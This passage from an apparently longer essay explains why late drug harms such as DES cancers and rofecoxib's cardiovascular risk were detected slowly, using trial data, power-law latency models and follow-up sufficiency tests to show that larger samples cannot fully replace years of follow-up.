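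A larger short trial would not have helped. Suppose a million pregnant women had taken DES in a trial in 1950, and researchers had examined every child until age five. About 500,000 of the children would have been girls, and about 500 of them would eventually have developed the cancer, but the researchers would almost certainly have found no cases.

Long follow-up of a small group could also have failed. A trial that gave DES to 1,000 women would have produced about 500 exposed daughters. At a risk of one in 1,000, researchers who followed all of them for 35 years would still have had a 61% chance of finding no case. For some years critics doubted that DES caused the cancer, partly because studies that followed groups of exposed daughters had found no cases. With a risk that low, this was weak evidence. The Boston doctors could find the link with only eight patients because the cancer was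 so rare in young women that a few cases stood out, and because DES had been in wide use for more than twenty years.

The cancer caused by DES is a clear example of a harm that nobody could have detected for about a decade. Many exposed daughters also had abnormal tissue in the vagina or an unusually shaped cervix or uterus. These changes began before birth, so a careful examination might have revealed some of them in childhood, but doctors had no reason to examine healthy little girls this way. Such examinations would have shown that DES affected the reproductive organs, but not that one daughter in 1,000 would develop cancer.

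## Late harms and harms that were only noticed late

The cancers caused by DES took at least a decade to appear. Researchers discover some other harms just as long after a drug's approval, even though those harms began within weeks or months of each patient's first dose. Latency is the time between a patient's first exposure and the start of the harm, while time to discovery runs from the day a treatment goes on sale until researchers recognise the harm. A long time to discovery is therefore only weak evidence of a long latency.

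Suppose 20,000 new patients start Lorvane each year, and doctors begin to suspect the drug after the third case of liver injury. If the risk is one in 50,000, the third case comes on average seven and a half years after launch. The first bladder cancers caused by the drug appear just after year eight, so both harms are noticed only after years of apparent safety. With ten times as many patients, the third liver injury would come after about nine months, but the cancers would still not appear until after year eight.

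To tell the two apart, researchers can plot the excess risk against time since first exposure. They divide each patient's follow-up into intervals counted from the first dose, whatever the calendar date. For each interval, they take the rate of the illness in patients on the drug and subtract the rate in similar people who never took it. On such a plot, Lorvane's liver injuries would all appear at the start and its cancers only after year eight. Without the comparison group, even a harmless drug would seem to cause late harm, because the risk of cancer and heart disease rises with age.

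An early harm can go unnoticed because it is rare, like Lorvane's liver injury, or because the same illness is common in people who don't take the drug. Doctors will ask what an otherwise healthy 40-year-old with liver failure has been taking, but they usually won't ask this when a 70-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack.

### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller designed to be easier on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs. Merck began selling it in May 1999 and withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then more than 80 million people had taken it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). The harm had taken more than five years to discover, and at first it also seemed to occur only long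 after patients started taking the drug.

The evidence that ended sales of rofecoxib came from APPROVe, a trial of whether the drug could prevent new bowel polyps in people who had already had one removed. The investigators gave 1,287 people 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 people a placebo, for a planned three years. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported 46 confirmed heart attacks, strokes and other events involving blood clots in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group. The relative risk was 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11).

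They also split the trial at 18 months:

| Months since start | Rofecoxib: events (rate per 100 person-years) | Placebo: events (rate per 100 person-years) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| 19–36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |

From this they concluded that the increased risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist who had long criticised the drug, told CBS News that this supposed delay was a key part of Merck's defence in lawsuits from patients. If the delay was real, nobody who had taken rofecoxib for only a year could blame it for a heart attack.

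The table gives weaker support for a delay than it seems to. The rate in the rofecoxib group rose only modestly between the two halves of the trial. Most of the change in relative risk came from the placebo group, whose rate fell by two-thirds although its members were getting older. If the placebo rate had stayed at 1.13, the relative risk in the second half would have been about 1.5. The confidence interval for the first half also includes 1.92, the estimate for the whole trial, so the results from those months are compatible with a risk that nearly doubled from the start. The investigators had also seen the curves before they chose to divide the trial at 18 months, and choosing a dividing point this way tends to exaggerate the contrast.

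### The correction

The investigators had supported their claim by testing whether the drug's relative effect changed over time. They reported a P value of 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a change that large in about one in a hundred trials. They said they had measured time on a logarithmic scale, on which the step from month 1 to month 2 counts as much as the step from month 12 to month 24, but they had actually used an ordinary linear scale.

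The journal published a correction in June 2006, and the blog post *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006) reproduces part of it. With logarithmic time, the P value was 0.07, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The correction removed the article's statements about an increase after 18 months. Merck (2006) had announced the error in May and maintained that it did not change the trial's results.

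Stephen Lagakos, a biostatistician who advised the journal, published a separate critique. According to Physician's First Watch (2006), a news digest from the journal's publisher, he argued that the data could not show that a course of less than 18 months was safe. Even the original P value of 0.01 would not have shown that. The test looks for a change in relative risk, so a significant result could mean that the risk rose from 1.5 to 3 or from 1 to 3.

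Lagakos was also concerned about patients who stopped treatment early, HealthDay reported. The trial counted events only up to 14 days after a patient's last dose, and 32% of the rofecoxib group stopped early, compared with 25% of the placebo group. Twenty-five patients on rofecoxib and seven on placebo stopped because of high blood pressure. If the drug put those 25 at particular risk, the patients who stayed on it were a healthier group, and the trial would not have counted a heart attack that one of the 25 had three weeks after stopping.

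Some reactions to the correction went too far in rejecting a delay. A second HealthDay article (2006) put the start of the risk at four to six months and quoted Nissen as saying there was now no delay. But a P value of 0.07 is not evidence that the risk was constant. The investigators acknowledged in a letter that they had left out events that occurred more than two weeks after patients stopped treatment, but added that the earlier divergence of the curves was not statistically significant.

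### Why curves can seem to part late

Two curves of cumulative incidence start together at zero, and they can stay close for a long time even if the drug does harm from the first day. Suppose each group has n people, and cases occur at a steady rate of a per person-year on the drug and b on placebo. After t years, the expected gap between the groups is n(a − b)t cases. Chance typically changes that gap by about √(n(a + b)t). The gap grows in proportion to t and the chance variation only in proportion to √t, so chance can easily hide the difference at first. The gap reaches twice the chance variation when:

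t = 4(a + b) / (n(a − b)²)

In APPROVe, a was 0.0150, b was 0.0078, and an average of about 1,140 people per group were under observation during the first 18 months. With these values, the formula gives a t of about 1.5 years. If the drug had raised the risk immediately and steadily, the curves would therefore have separated clearly at around 18 months, which is when they seemed to separate.

A larger trial could distinguish a harm that was only noticed late from one that began late. The formula has n in the denominator, so if the harm was there from the start, the curves would separate after about eight weeks with ten times as many people. They would not separate before 18 months in a trial of any size if rofecoxib did no harm until then.

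### What later data showed

VIGOR, a larger trial, gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. It found a relative risk of 2.38 for cardiovascular events with rofecoxib, and the cardiologists Karha and Topol pointed out that the two groups' event curves had diverged by 30 days. However, VIGOR used 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the dose in APPROVe, and naproxen could have caused some of the difference by protecting the heart.

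When researchers pooled the trials available by 2001, patients on rofecoxib had about twice as many heart attacks as those on comparison treatments, both in trials shorter than six months (relative risk 2.3) and in longer ones (2.2). That early risk is hard to reconcile with an 18-month delay, though the result again depended heavily on comparisons with naproxen. Another team pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials of rofecoxib. In those completed by December 2000, the relative risk of death or a cardiovascular event was already 2.18, but the confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 5.81. By September 2004 the estimate was 1.43, with an interval of 1.16 to 1.76. Merck told MDedge that the team's methods were flawed, and all the team's researchers had worked as consultants for people suing the company.

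*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the final analysis of APPROVe, addressed the problem of patients who had stopped early. John Baron and his colleagues tried to follow everyone for at least a year after treatment ended and succeeded with 84%. They counted 59 heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. The hazard was 1.79 times as high with rofecoxib, and this ratio did not change substantially over time. They considered the data compatible with an early increase in risk. According to MDedge, Baron also cautioned that the numbers were too small to show exactly when the risk began and ended.

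Moslemzadeh and her colleagues studied the timing of the risk in British general practitioners' records, comparing 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure with 10,745 users who did not. Patients who had taken the drug continuously for up to three months had little or no extra risk. The risk was 28% higher after three to six months and 25% higher after more than six months, so it did not keep rising. Bresalier and his co-authors cite two studies that conflict with this pattern. One found a raised risk only during the first 90 days, and the other found no increase at doses of 25 mg or less. A delay of some months therefore remains possible, especially at the lower dose, but little evidence still supports a delay of 18 months.

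The British study also shows why discovery took so long. Using data from only the first two years of sales, it estimated that current users had a 48% higher risk than past users, but the confidence interval ran from 5% lower to 132% higher. With three years of data, the estimate was 46% higher, with an interval of 18% to 81%. The extra year hardly changed the estimate but supplied more cases, which a larger database could have supplied sooner.

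A second method compared each patient's use of rofecoxib just before the event with their use some months earlier. It detected the harm with two years of data, although growing sales of a drug can inflate such estimates. A Danish study in 2025 found that a similar method could have detected the harm after 18 months. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found a strong association between rofecoxib and heart attacks in European records from as early as the third quarter of 2000. Voluntary reports from doctors were much less useful because, as *The Tell-Tale Heart* notes, a doctor in those years would have been very unlikely to connect a heart attack with rofecoxib.

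A trial could also have found rofecoxib's harm early. At the rates in APPROVe, and if the excess was steady from the start, a trial with about 3,400 people in each group would have had an 80% chance of detecting it within a year. Detecting the harm therefore did not require the five years that rofecoxib was on the market.

### How common late harms are

If some harms famous for being discovered late in fact began early, harms with a long latency may be rarer than they seem. Drug regulators have assumed something like this since the 1990s. The ICH guideline, reproduced in full in FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety for Drugs* (1995), requires only limited long-term data on the grounds that most adverse events first occur within the first few months of treatment.

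The patient numbers in the guideline are meant to reveal fairly common harms. If a company treats 100 patients for a year, which the guideline considers acceptable, and none has a serious reaction, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% for the risk over that year. A harm that affected one patient in 100 in the second half of the year would have a 37% chance of going unseen. Companies often study more people, but not always many more. Of the 84 drugs for long-term use that Duijnhoven and colleagues examined, only 25 had been given to more than 1,000 people for a year before approval.

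The guideline also acknowledges that information on when adverse events occur with different classes of drugs was incomplete. Short trials could not have filled that gap, because a six-month trial can detect only harms that begin within those six months.

Following a few patients for longer does not correct this. Suppose a company follows the guideline, treating 1,500 people for at least three months, 600 of them for at least six and 100 of those for a year. About 91% of the total observation time then falls in the first six months. A harm with a constant hazard would have about 91% of its recorded cases in those months, so it would look like an early harm. To avoid this error, researchers have to divide the cases in each interval by the person-years observed in that interval. They cannot calculate a rate for years two to ten because this trial has no person-years in that period.

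Reports from ordinary medical practice have no such cut-off. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* (Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues, 2019) used reports of suspected side effects that the Dutch national centre had collected since 1986. Most side effects in that database have a median onset of one or two days after the patient starts the drug, but the study examined 3,247 combinations of a drug and a side effect with a median onset of at least a week. Its results imply that, among combinations with at least five reports that also appeared in the drug's official product information, roughly 2,900 had a median of a week or more, and about 680 of those had a median of two months or more.

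Slower reactions are therefore not unusual, but these figures are little help in studying reactions that take several years to appear. The longest category begins at 60 days, so it groups a reaction after three months with one after ten years. The reports are also biased towards early onset. As Scholl and his colleagues explain, people are less likely to connect an illness with a drug they started long ago, and they may wrongly blame a drug they started yesterday. Suppose doctors report one in ten reactions that begin in the first week, but only one in 1,000 that begin after five years. If the two were equally common, the early ones would outnumber the late ones in the database by a hundred to one.

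Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of treatments that cause late harms. An estimate would be too high if it counted late discoveries and too low if it counted reported reactions. Premise 1 requires only that some treatments cause late harms, and DES is enough to show that. It does not follow that a typical new drug will cause serious harm after ten years.

### Which treatments are most likely to cause them

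Late harms are a particular concern with treatments that alter DNA or leave long-lived cells in the body. CIOMS notes that regulators commonly require more than 15 years of follow-up after gene therapy. It also cites CAR-T therapy, in which doctors engineer a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer. Some patients have later developed a second cancer. Certain older cancer drugs can also cause new cancers by damaging DNA, and drugs that suppress the immune system can make cancer more likely.

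Long-term use also raises concern, because a drug can accumulate in the body or, like natalizumab, become more dangerous with each year of treatment. A drug that is taken for a week and leaves the body within days is less likely to cause harm years later. But DES caused cancer in daughters exposed only before birth, so a short course is less reassuring during pregnancy or early childhood.

Late harms can also emerge because a treatment works. People with HIV once died too young for the cardiovascular effects of their drugs to matter much, but many now live long enough to be at risk. Children with some rare diseases that used to be fatal now reach adulthood, when side effects of their treatment may appear for the first time. Most of these patients would still choose the treatment, but nobody could have studied its late effects until patients survived long enough to develop them.

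The ICH guideline does call for larger or longer studies when there is reason to suspect a late harm, whether from animal studies, experience with related drugs or the way the drug behaves in the body. A treatment that works in an entirely new way has no related drugs with a long record, so doctors will lack one of these warnings for the treatments they understand least.

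## How the number of people trades against years of follow-up

Following 10,000 people on a new drug for one year gives as many person-years as following 1,000 people for ten, but the two studies are equally informative only if the hazard stays constant over time. If it rises, extra people can still replace some of the years, but the number needed soon becomes enormous.

### What the person-year assumes

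Trial designers often assume a constant hazard. Chen (2013), in *Statistical issues and challenges in immuno-oncology*, warns that this assumption can lead them to miscalculate a trial's length and its chance of detecting an effect when a cancer drug acts through the immune system and takes time to work.

The SAVVY project, a collaboration between drug companies and universities, tested how much the assumption of a constant hazard matters for side effects. Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2021), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, examined 186 types of side effect in 17 randomised trials, with a median follow-up of about two and a half years. They converted each rate per person-year, r, into a risk over time t with the formula 1 − e<sup>−rt</sup>, which is correct if the hazard is constant. They compared the results with estimates from the Aalen-Johansen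 estimator, which works however the hazard changes over time.

The risks calculated from rates were on average 2.1 times as high as they should have been, mostly because the formula ignores "competing events". Many patients died, stopped treatment or otherwise reached a point at which the trial no longer recorded their side effects, and the formula treats them as if they could still have had the side effect later. When the team allowed for competing events but still assumed a constant hazard, the risks were only 13% too high. Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024), summarising the project, call the constant-hazard assumption "hardly an issue" once researchers account for competing events.

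A rate is an average over a trial's follow-up, so multiplying it by the length of that follow-up gives roughly the number of cases that researchers counted, whether those cases came early or late. Applying the rate to a different period can cause serious errors. Suissa (2015), in *The Number Needed to Treat*, describes a two-year trial of hip protectors for frail elderly people. Its investigators extended the fracture rate to five years and reported that protecting eight people for that long would prevent one fracture, although the trial had no data on years three to five.

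Suissa also invented a trial in which rates mislead within a single year. Of 1,000 patients on a drug called Feclad, 238 had liver failure, compared with 324 of 1,000 on placebo. Based on cases per person-year, doctors would have to treat five patients for a year to prevent one liver failure. But the cumulative incidence at one year was 44.1% on Feclad and 45.4% on placebo, so they would actually have to treat 77. Because 60% of all patients left before the year was over, most of the person-years came from the early months, when Feclad seemed to help.

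### Doubling the people or doubling the time

Breckenkamp, Berg-Beckhoff and colleagues (2009), in *Feasibility of a cohort study on health risks caused by occupational exposure*, considered how to study Germans exposed to radio waves at work. They calculated how many deaths to expect in groups of different sizes. These are their figures for men:

| Men | Years of follow-up | Person-years | Expected deaths |
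|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 15 | 44,464 | 347 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 88,929 | 695 |
| 5,000 | 30 | 96,535 | 1,624 |

(The person-years are lower than men multiplied by years because the calculation assumed a five-year lag and allowed for deaths and drop-outs.)

Doubling the number of men doubles the expected deaths, while doubling the follow-up time multiplies them by almost five. The longer follow-up only slightly more than doubles the person-years, so the rest of the increase comes from the death rate, which rises from about 8 to 17 per 1,000 person-years. As Breckenkamp and colleagues note, the rate rises because the men are getting older.

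The table counts deaths from all causes, most of which would occur even if radio waves were harmless, so it is not evidence of a long latency. Long follow-up would be useful here even if the harm began at once. If radio waves raised everyone's death rate by 50% from the first day, they would cause many more deaths a year among men of 70 than among men of 40.

For rare diseases, even 30 years of follow-up is barely long enough. Among 10,000 men followed for that long, the team expected 12 deaths from brain cancer, just enough to detect a doubling of the risk. They concluded that a new study could not give meaningful results within a few years and that only a study based on past exposures would be suitable.

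### How steep the trade is

To see the effect of latency, suppose the cumulative risk of a harm caused by a drug grows as A × t<sup>k</sup>, where t is the length of follow-up, A sets the size of the risk and k sets how sharply it accelerates. Doubling the follow-up doubles the cases if k is 1, when the hazard is constant, but multiplies them by 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, if k is 5.

A group of N people followed for time t will have about N × A × t<sup>k</sup> cases due to the drug. Halving t divides this number by 2<sup>k</sup>, so getting the same number of cases in half the time takes 2<sup>k</sup> times as many people.

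That calculation is sufficient only if the illness almost never occurs without the drug. If it has a constant background rate of b per person-year, the group will also have about Nbt background cases, and chance will typically change that number by about √(Nbt). The ratio of the drug's cases to this chance variation, often called the signal-to-noise ratio, is:

N A t<sup>k</sup> / √(N b t) = √N × A × t<sup>k − ½</sup> / √b

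Halving t divides this ratio by 2<sup>k − ½</sup>. To restore it, √N has to grow by the same factor, so N has to grow by the square of that factor, 2<sup>2k − 1</sup>.

| k | People needed for a result in half the time, no background | The same, with a constant background | People needed for a result in a tenth of the time, with a constant background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 10 times |
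| 2 | 4 times | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 4 | 16 times | 128 times | 10 million times |
| 5 | 32 times | 512 times | 1 billion times |

In the first row, doubling the number of people can make up for halving the follow-up time, as the person-year measure implies. In the lower rows, replacing the same share of time takes many more people, because an early person-year adds as many background cases as a late one but almost none of the harm. If the background rate rises as participants age, somewhat fewer extra people are needed, because the later years then add more chance variation too.

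### What determines k

The theory that cancer needs several changes in the same line of cells predicts a high k. Suppose each change happens at random at a low, constant rate u. Each then has about a ut chance of having happened by time t, so the chance that all k have happened is about (ut)<sup>k</sup>. If the changes must come in a fixed order, the chance is smaller but still grows as t<sup>k</sup>. The hazard then grows as t<sup>k − 1</sup>, and *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution* gives the result in this form. For a drug that causes the first change at once, k is the number of changes still to come. In the earlier example with three still to come, the share of susceptible patients who have all three grows from 0.1% after one year to 0.8% after two, about a sevenfold increase, which is close to 2<sup>3</sup>.

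Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, compared this theory with deaths from 17 types of cancer in England and Wales. For cancers of the stomach, bowel and several other organs, the death rate between ages 25 and 74 rose roughly as the sixth power of age, as it would if cancer required seven changes. They warned that this did not prove there were seven. Fewer changes could produce the same curve if one of them became more frequent with age, and death rates from some other diseases, such as coronary thrombosis, rose similarly.

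The power law is also only an approximation for the early part of the curve, because cumulative incidence cannot exceed the susceptible share and must eventually level off. *The multistep pathogenic hypothesis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, a 2026 paper on a fatal nerve disease, points out that the formula cannot apply at ages where incidence has stopped accelerating. The early part matters for a short study, but researchers have the fewest cases there to check the formula against.

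A rise with age could also reflect ageing itself, as in the radio-wave table. To estimate k for a treatment, researchers need to know how risk grows with time since first exposure. Smoking provides some of the best evidence, because many people have smoked different amounts for different lengths of time.

*Cigarette smoking and bronchial carcinoma* (Doll and Peto, 1978) used 20 years of data on British doctors. Among regular smokers who had started between ages 16 and 25, the yearly rate of lung cancer was proportional to (cigarettes per day + 6)<sup>2</sup> × (age − 22.5)<sup>4.5</sup>. By this formula, smoking 40 cigarettes a day instead of 20 roughly triples the rate at a given age. If daily smoking stays the same, the rate rises 23-fold between ages 42.5 and 62.5. Doll and Peto cautioned that the dose part of the formula was subject to "serious systematic biases".

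Julian Peto (2012), in *That the effects of smoking should be measured in pack-years*, uses a simpler version, in which the extra rate of lung cancer in smokers is proportional to cigarettes per day and to the fourth power of years of smoking. The cumulative extra risk therefore grows as the fifth power of those years, so k is 5. He objects to the pack-year, which is one packet a day for one year, because it can mislead in much the same way as the person-year. Half a packet a day for 40 years and two packets a day for ten years both make 20 pack-years, but by his formula the extra rate is 64 times higher in the first case.

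Peto's figures show how hard it would have been to discover the harm early. For someone who smokes a packet a day from age 15, they imply a cumulative extra risk of 2.7% by age 60 but only about one in two million by age 20. If the formula held at such young ages, a study that followed smokers from 15 to 20 would have needed more than 90 million of them for the extra cases to reach twice the chance variation in the background. A study that followed 1,000 smokers to age 60 would have found about 27 extra cases on top of one or two background cases.

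National lung cancer rates can still be "very misleadingly low" a few decades after smoking becomes widespread, Richard Peto writes in *Influence of dose and duration of smoking on lung cancer rates*. He estimates that smoking three times as many cigarettes a day roughly triples the effect, while smoking for three times as long might multiply it by 100.

Asbestos separates latency from ageing more clearly, because mesothelioma is rare in people who were never exposed. Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, studied 17,800 North American insulation workers. The death rate from mesothelioma rose as the third or fourth power of time since first exposure, so k was between 4 and 5. The age at which a man first worked with asbestos made little or no difference.

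Animal experiments can give even higher values of k. In *Dose and time relationships for tumor induction in the liver and esophagus*, Peto, Gray and colleagues gave two carcinogens to 4,080 rats in their drinking water and found that k was about 7. Oesophageal tumours also increased as the cube of the dose of one carcinogen, so producing as many in half the time would have taken about five times the dose. In an earlier analysis of animal experiments, *Statistical Analysis of the Bio-assay of Continuous Carcinogens* (1972), Peto, Lee and Paige concluded that a power law was more suitable than a log-normal curve. If latencies did follow a log-normal curve, a short study would find even fewer cases, because the earliest ones would be scarcer.

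Some late harms rise less steeply than this. Biogen's yearly figures for PML in patients taking natalizumab imply a k of about 3 over the first six years. A drug that caused only the last change needed for a cancer could have a k close to 1 in older patients, because many of them would already have the earlier changes. Nobody knows k in advance for a new treatment.

### Eight billion people for one year

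Suppose a drug causes a cancer in 1% of the people who take it for 20 years, k is 5, and the same cancer has a background rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. Then A is 0.01 / 20<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 in a billion.

If all eight billion people on Earth took the drug for a year, it would cause about 25 cases. There would also be about eight million background cases, and chance would typically change that number by about 2,800, so the drug's cases would be undetectable. If 10,000 people took the drug for 20 years, it would cause about 100 cases on top of 200 background cases. Chance typically changes that background by about 14, so the excess would be obvious.

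The signal-to-noise ratio in the 20-year study is about 7. Reaching the same ratio sooner would take these numbers of people:

| Years of follow-up | People needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 |
| 15 | 133,000 |
| 10 | 5.1 million |
| 5 | 2.6 billion |
| 1 | 5,100 trillion |

If AI systems made it possible to recruit a million participants instead of 10,000, the wait would fall from 20 years to 12. But even enrolling everyone in the world would reduce it only to about four and a half years.

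If the cancer never occurred without the drug, adding people would shorten the follow-up much more. By the formula, a group of 10,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one case after about ten years, and a group of a million would have the same chance after about four.

Statisticians face a similar trade-off in cancer trials when a treatment takes time to work. *Properties of the weighted log-rank test in the design of confirmatory studies* (2018) gives the number of events, such as deaths, that a trial needs for a 90% chance of detecting a benefit. With the standard test, the number rises from 258 if the benefit is immediate to 1,436 for the longest delay considered. A test that gives more weight to later events needs only 741 for the longest delay, but 369 if the benefit is immediate. *Quantifying treatment differences in confirmatory trials under non-proportional hazards* (2019)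 calls the required samples "unrealistically big" for medium and long delays.

Following patients for longer can reduce the number needed. *Group Sequential Design for Non-Proportional Hazards* (2023) demonstrates this with a treatment that does nothing for four months and then reduces the hazard by 40%. A three-month trial of that treatment would have no effect to detect, even with a million patients.

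### Where more people stop helping

A power law implies that a few cases occur almost immediately, which may not be true. *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom* covers people who worked with blue asbestos in Western Australia.

By the end of 2008, the Wittenoom study had recorded 329 cases. The shortest time from first exposure to diagnosis was 12 years and 9 months, and the average was 35 years. Peto, Seidman and Selikoff likewise found that their formula predicted too many deaths in the first 15 years.

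Some researchers therefore count time from ten years after exposure. According to *Software for Apportionment of Asbestos-Related Mesotheliomas*, there is almost no risk of mesothelioma in the first ten years, so models often make the rate proportional to (t − 10)<sup>2</sup>. This gives very similar results to t<sup>3</sup> with no lag. When scaled to match, the two curves stay within about 10% of each other between 20 and 50 years after exposure.

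The two curves differ at five years. The formula that Peto and his colleagues fitted to the insulation workers has no lag and implies about nine deaths in the first five years among a million such workers. Because mesothelioma is otherwise so rare, nine deaths might be enough to raise concern. With a ten-year lag there would be no deaths in that period, so a larger study would not help. Data from later years that fit both curves cannot show which is right.

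Lorvane's cancer has a fixed minimum latency of eight years. Suppose the cases that appear by year ten are spread evenly over years nine and ten. If the million-person study continued that long, it would have about 400 extra cancers each month after the eighth anniversary, on top of a monthly background of about 1,600 that typically varies by 40 through chance. The thousand-person study would need most of the two years to find a convincing excess. The additional 999,000 people would therefore reveal the excess nearly two years sooner, but still not before the eighth anniversary.

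Bias sets another limit. People on a new drug may see their doctors more often, for example, and so have more cancers diagnosed. Suppose errors of this kind change the apparent background rate by a fraction d. The drug's cases exceed the error only when:

t<sup>k − 1</sup> > d × b / A

N does not appear in this formula, because adding people increases the false excess as fast as the real one. In the example with a 1% risk at 20 years, a 1% error in the background would hide the drug's effect for the first seven and a half years, and a 10% error would hide it for more than 13. A randomised trial with a placebo group avoids many such errors. But if all eight billion people took the drug, researchers would have no comparison group and would have to use earlier records. A change of 0.1% in how often doctors diagnosed the cancer would then add or remove 8,000 cases, compared with the 25 caused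 by the drug.

Premise 3 is therefore correct before L, but after L, if latencies vary widely, more people can replace some of the wait. Suppose 10,000 people would reveal a harm in ten years and researchers want the answer in two. If k is 5 and the illness has a constant background rate, they need about 20 billion people. If the illness never occurs without the drug, they need about 31 million, which is possible for a popular drug. This works only if the first cases can appear within two years, and even then researchers would learn that the drug was harmful but not how many people it would eventually harm.

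## Why early counts cannot show how many people will be harmed in the end

The number of early cases of a late harm is a poor guide to how many more to expect. On average, the count by time t equals N × p × F(t), where N is the number of people treated, p is the share of them who will eventually be harmed, and F(t) is the share of those harms that have appeared by time t. Dividing the count by N therefore gives an estimate only of the product p × F(t). A drug that harms a few people quickly can have the same early count per person treated as one that harms many people slowly.

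Imagine that a new drug has caused ten cases of an illness per million users by the end of year two, and that the illness never occurs without the drug. That count is compatible with every row of this table:

| Share of eventual cases that have appeared by year two | People the drug will eventually harm |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 per million |
| 10% | 100 per million |
| 1% | 1,000 per million |
| 0.1% | 10,000 per million, or 1% of everyone who took it |

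More users would make the estimate of the product more precise, but would not show the value of each factor. With ten cases among a million people, the 95% confidence interval for the product is about 5 to 18 per million. A thousand cases among 100 million people would narrow it to 9.4 to 10.6 per million, but all four rows would still be consistent with the data.

The dates of the cases give some more information. If they all occurred in the first month, the harm is probably over, unless some people have a much longer latency than the rest. If cases are becoming more frequent, more are almost certainly on the way, but the dates don't show how many. Suppose the cumulative incidence grows as the cube of time, one of the power laws that late harms can follow, and then stops abruptly. The drug will have harmed 156 people per million if the growth stops in year 5, 1,250 if it stops in year 10,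 and 10,000 if it stops in year 20. These three curves are identical for the first five years, so even a trial of a billion people could not distinguish them before then. Statisticians call quantities like p and F(t) non-identifiable when different values predict exactly the same data.

### Waiting for the curve to flatten

People leave a study at different times, so researchers usually estimate cumulative incidence with the Kaplan-Meier method. Each time someone falls ill, they calculate what fraction of the people under observation at that point stayed well, and they multiply these fractions together. For example, if 100 people start a drug and one soon falls ill, 99% have stayed well. Twenty others then move abroad and leave the study. When the next person falls ill, 78 of the 79 people still under observation stay well, so the estimated share still well is 99% × 78/79, or 97.7%, and the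 cumulative incidence is 2.3%. Dividing two cases by 100 people would give only 2%, because it ignores the chance that some of those who moved away fell ill later.

On a graph, this estimate rises as cases appear and levels off at p, the susceptible share, once all the cases have appeared.

The statistical methods for such curves come mostly from cancer research, where the people who never have the event are cured patients. In 1949, Boag fitted a model of this kind to data on 121 women with breast cancer. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) replots his data. The curve of deaths ends at about 70%, which suggests that 30% of the women were cured, with a confidence interval of 19% to 48%. The curve is nearly flat from about 90 months after diagnosis, but one woman died at 120 months. If the study had closed at 110 months, the curve would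 have looked flat and the estimate of the cured share would have been slightly too high.

Maller and Zhou proved in 1992 that the height of the curve is a consistent estimate of p if follow-up reaches the longest latency. This means that the estimate gets ever closer to the true value as the number of people grows. If follow-up is shorter, the estimate stays too low no matter how many people are included.

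For Lorvane's cancer, p is 4% and the longest latency is 25 years. If researchers followed a million users for 15 years and subtracted the background, they would estimate about 2.8%, with a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points. That estimate would be 30% too low. A study of 1,000 users over 25 years would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, but its estimate would be centred on 4%.

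The curve for Lorvane's cancer stays flat at zero for the first eight years, so a flat curve does not prove that follow-up has been long enough.

### How long is long enough

Few studies can strictly meet the condition in Maller and Zhou's theorem. Some cancers can return after 20 years, and nobody can name a date after which a return is impossible. Yuen and Musta therefore propose a weaker condition, calling follow-up "practically" sufficient when only a small share of the eventual cases, such as 1%, is still to come. With that share, F(t) must exceed 0.99. The estimate of p is then too low by less than 1% of its value, which is usually much less than the error from chance.

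One test of how many cases are still to come uses the rate of new cases at the end of the study. Say a study lasts 20 years, 4% of participants have been harmed, and doctors are confident that no case will appear after year 30. If 1% of the eventual cases were still to come, that would be about 40 cases per 100,000 participants over the next ten years. If the rate doesn't rise after year 20, the rate at year 20 must be at least the average over those ten years, about four per 100,000 a year. A rate clearly below that means that fewer than 1% of the eventual cases are still to come. A larger study does help here, because it measures the final rate more precisely.

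Yuen and Musta tried the test on two sets of breast cancer patients. One had fewer than 300 patients, with follow-up of up to 171 months. The last relapse or death occurred at 80 months, and the curve was flat from then on. They then repeated the analysis as if the study had ended earlier. Follow-up was sufficient by the better of their two tests, with a threshold of 1%, if the study ended at 150 months, but not if it ended at 130 months, more than four years after the last relapse or death.

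The other set contained 1,233 American patients diagnosed with breast cancer in 1992. The last recorded death from the cancer came after 341 months. Even after 347 months, or about 29 years, follow-up was insufficient at the 1% threshold. It was sufficient at a 2.5% threshold, but only assuming that deaths from the cancer become negligible after 360 months. When Yuen and Musta moved that limit to 480 months, follow-up was again insufficient.

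The result can also depend on which assumption a test starts from. Yuen and Musta assume that follow-up is too short unless the data show otherwise, while an alternative test assumes the opposite. When they cut the smaller study off at 90 months, neither test could reject its starting assumption. Yuen and Musta consider their test safer when there is doubt, because wrongly assuming that follow-up is long enough does more damage than wrongly assuming that it is too short.

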